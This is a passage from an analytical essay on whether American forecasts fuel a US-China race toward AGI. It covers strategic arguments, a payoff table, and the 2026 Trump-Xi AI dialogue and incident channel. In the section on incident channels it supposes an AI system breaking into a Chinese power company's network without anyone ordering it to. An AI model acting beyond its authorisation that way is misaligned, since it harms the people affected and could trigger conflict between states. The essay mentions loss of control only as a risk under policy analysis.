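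Chinese technology websites summarised both forecasts, but there is no public sign that either changed a decision in Beijing. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, and the official headline stressed self-reliance and practical applications. The AI Plus policy of that August was also about applications, which does not suggest that the forecasts had frightened the government into racing.

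### How a forecast could create a race

According to one argument, American forecasts could start the race they describe. In this scenario, Americans come to believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, and that China is trying to be first. Their government therefore speeds up AI development, drops safety rules and tries to hold China back. Chinese leaders, who had been more interested in using AI than in winning a race to AGI, conclude from this that AGI must be decisive and that the United States intends to use it against them. They begin a crash programme, which makes the American forecast look correct.

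Lovely and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who calls the race a fiction, dispute the claim that Beijing was already racing. Rendall and colleagues largely agree with them. They quote Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Zuckerberg's call a month earlier for actions that speed up American innovation and slow America's rivals. A Chinese planner could draw an alarming conclusion from such public statements alone.

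Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, everything that supporters of a sprint believe, and try to show that the sprint would still be a mistake. Supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could do so only if it arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Supporters also assume that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

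If all this is true, the rival understands it too, and has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Chinese leaders would stay calm only if they did not grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project or expected to win themselves. Failing to grasp the stakes would contradict the assumption. They would probably know about a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity, and if they expected to win, American victory would be far from certain. A country that escaped an attack would then have to keep control of a machine able to defeat great powers. If it did, the few people commanding the machine could overpower their own democracy.

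Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint even to winning the race. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt.

Whether this follows depends on how likely the dangers are. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 and losing to a rival is worth 0, as in the first section's game. Suppose also that winning safely is worth 10, and that a war, a loss of control or a tyranny at home is as bad as losing. A state that races alone then gets 10 only if it avoids all three dangers.

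| Chance of avoiding each danger | Chance of avoiding all three | Value of racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 51% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 73% | 7.3 |

With these numbers, mutual restraint is better than racing alone if the chance of avoiding each danger is below about 74 per cent. Above that, racing alone is better, and the state is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They show convincingly that it would be catastrophic, but an official who thinks it very unlikely can accept their whole argument and still want to race.

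They also assume that both governments already understand what superintelligence would mean, whereas the self-fulfilling argument depends on China being unconvinced at first, so the two arguments describe different stages. If Beijing is not convinced, public American forecasts and an American crash programme are among the things most likely to convince it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them underestimate the danger of losing control but also less likely to start a war over it.

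### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the rivalry is real and China would compete whatever Americans predicted. Xi told the Politburo in October 2018, years before Aschenbrenner's essay, that China should occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was a strategic height for which the major powers were competing. The American chip controls also have a justification that doesn't depend on AGI, because advanced chips help to design weapons and run surveillance systems.

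This reply refutes the claim that Americans invented the rivalry. It leaves open whether they are making it worse, or turning it from a competition over industry into a race to build a single decisive AI system. Xi's words in 2018 could describe either kind of contest, but the policies that followed look much more like industrial competition.

Another reply is that competition among American companies would determine the pace of AI development even if China had no AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google rushed to release a rival because it feared for its search business. American laboratories also have far more computing power than they need to stay just ahead of China, which suggests that they are mainly competing with each other.

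If so, correcting the forecasts about China would do little to slow American AI. It might still affect government policy, where the China argument has its effect. Companies racing each other can accept a rule that binds them all, because none loses ground to the others. But fear of losing ground to China makes such a rule look dangerous, so an exaggerated view of China could prolong a race that began for other reasons.

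China's response is hard to judge because a Chinese official who sees American companies spending heavily may not care whether they are trying to beat each other or China. Soviet planners could likewise see the Minuteman missiles but not the bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress that had produced them.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed days later that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology. The Washington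 Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that it would be the first such dialogue under Trump's administration.

The two governments agreed on more when Xi visited Washington in September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese state news agency published *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Xinhua, 2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) gives the official Chinese account of that meeting, and Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to American reporters. The table compares the two sides' accounts.

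| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | Continued dialogue on risks and benefits, joint efforts against misuse, and human control of AI |
| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI, and people always involved in military decisions that use it | Better communication to prevent safety risks, and AI always under human control |

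The White House said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but in both Chinese accounts Xi speaks of artificial intelligence. The Xinhua summary of the September meeting leaves out the incident channel, and its summary of the November meeting leaves out guardrails and military decisions. The differences between the accounts show which points each government most wanted its own public to hear. They don't show that China rejected the points Xinhua left out, because short official summaries are rarely complete.

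The commitments are also vague. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected it to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ.

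Trump's position moved back and forth. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

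Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced the joint guardrails. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That went further than the Biden agreement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government had published a text.

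The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over American restrictions on the most advanced AI chips as the two leaders met.

### Whether talks can change the beliefs

An incident channel would help most when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI system built by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network without anyone ordering it to. Chinese officials would see an American intrusion and might prepare to retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might calm them. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same warning, so the technical details would matter more than the warning itself.

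Exchanging test methods could help American and Chinese officials judge AI capabilities. If they ran the same tests on the same released models, they would at least have the same results to argue from. They would still know little about unreleased models, and agreement that China was close behind could make Washington more anxious.

Beliefs about intentions are harder to address through talks. Xi and Trump can each say that AI should stay under human control whether or not they have ordered a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman put their hope in verification instead. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the ordinary economy, and that arms control has worked before under these conditions. For now this looks too hopeful, since American companies train their most advanced models in commercial data centres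 and sell them to the public.

Neither government has published anything that addresses the belief that the winner takes everything. A president who thinks that "whoever wins AI, wins" can welcome a hotline and still refuse to slow down, because a hotline reduces the risk of accidental war but doesn't change what he expects the winner to gain. After the May summit, specialists quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. A comment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai gave a more optimistic view of the long term.

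The talks may matter more for domestic policy. Abiri found that American politicians were reluctant to restrict AI unless rivals accepted comparable limits. If the two governments ever put joint guardrails in writing, the guardrails would meet that condition and remove the strongest argument against domestic rules. They would only need to give each government a reason to expect that the other would be bound too, even if Americans' views of Chinese intentions stayed the same.

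### The five questions

American officials have been roughly right about how far behind China is in AI. The claim that Beijing is already sprinting towards AGI goes beyond the public evidence, and anyone who states it as fact is inflating the threat. No one can yet check the forecast that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest.

The best-supported belief about China shaped policy the most. When officials introduced the chip controls, they cited China's public ambitions and its military use of computing, which were well-founded concerns. The unsupported belief in a Chinese sprint produced a proposal that Congress did not adopt. Fear of China also helped the case for deregulation, but Trump and the companies wanted deregulation anyway, and the same fear had not stopped Biden from regulating.

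How far the United States has overreacted is therefore hard to measure. Chip controls would make sense even against a military rival that was not seeking AGI, though perhaps not controls this broad. Cutting safety rules is harder to justify. If China is more than six months behind and not sprinting toward AGI, the United States could have used some of its lead for testing, and modest testing rules might not have taken up much of it.

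China retaliated against the controls with its own restrictions on metals. It also steered companies away from American chips and appears to have put more money into making its own. But it has not responded with a national project to reach AGI first, as it would if the self-fulfilling argument were right. Since 2025 its policy has focused on spreading AI through the economy.

China has wanted its own chips since at least 2014, and American restraint would not have changed that. The export controls probably made China pursue that aim faster and left it less willing to depend on American suppliers again. On the evidence up to November 2026, American policy has intensified a real competition over chips, while the race to AGI remains mostly a contest among American companies.
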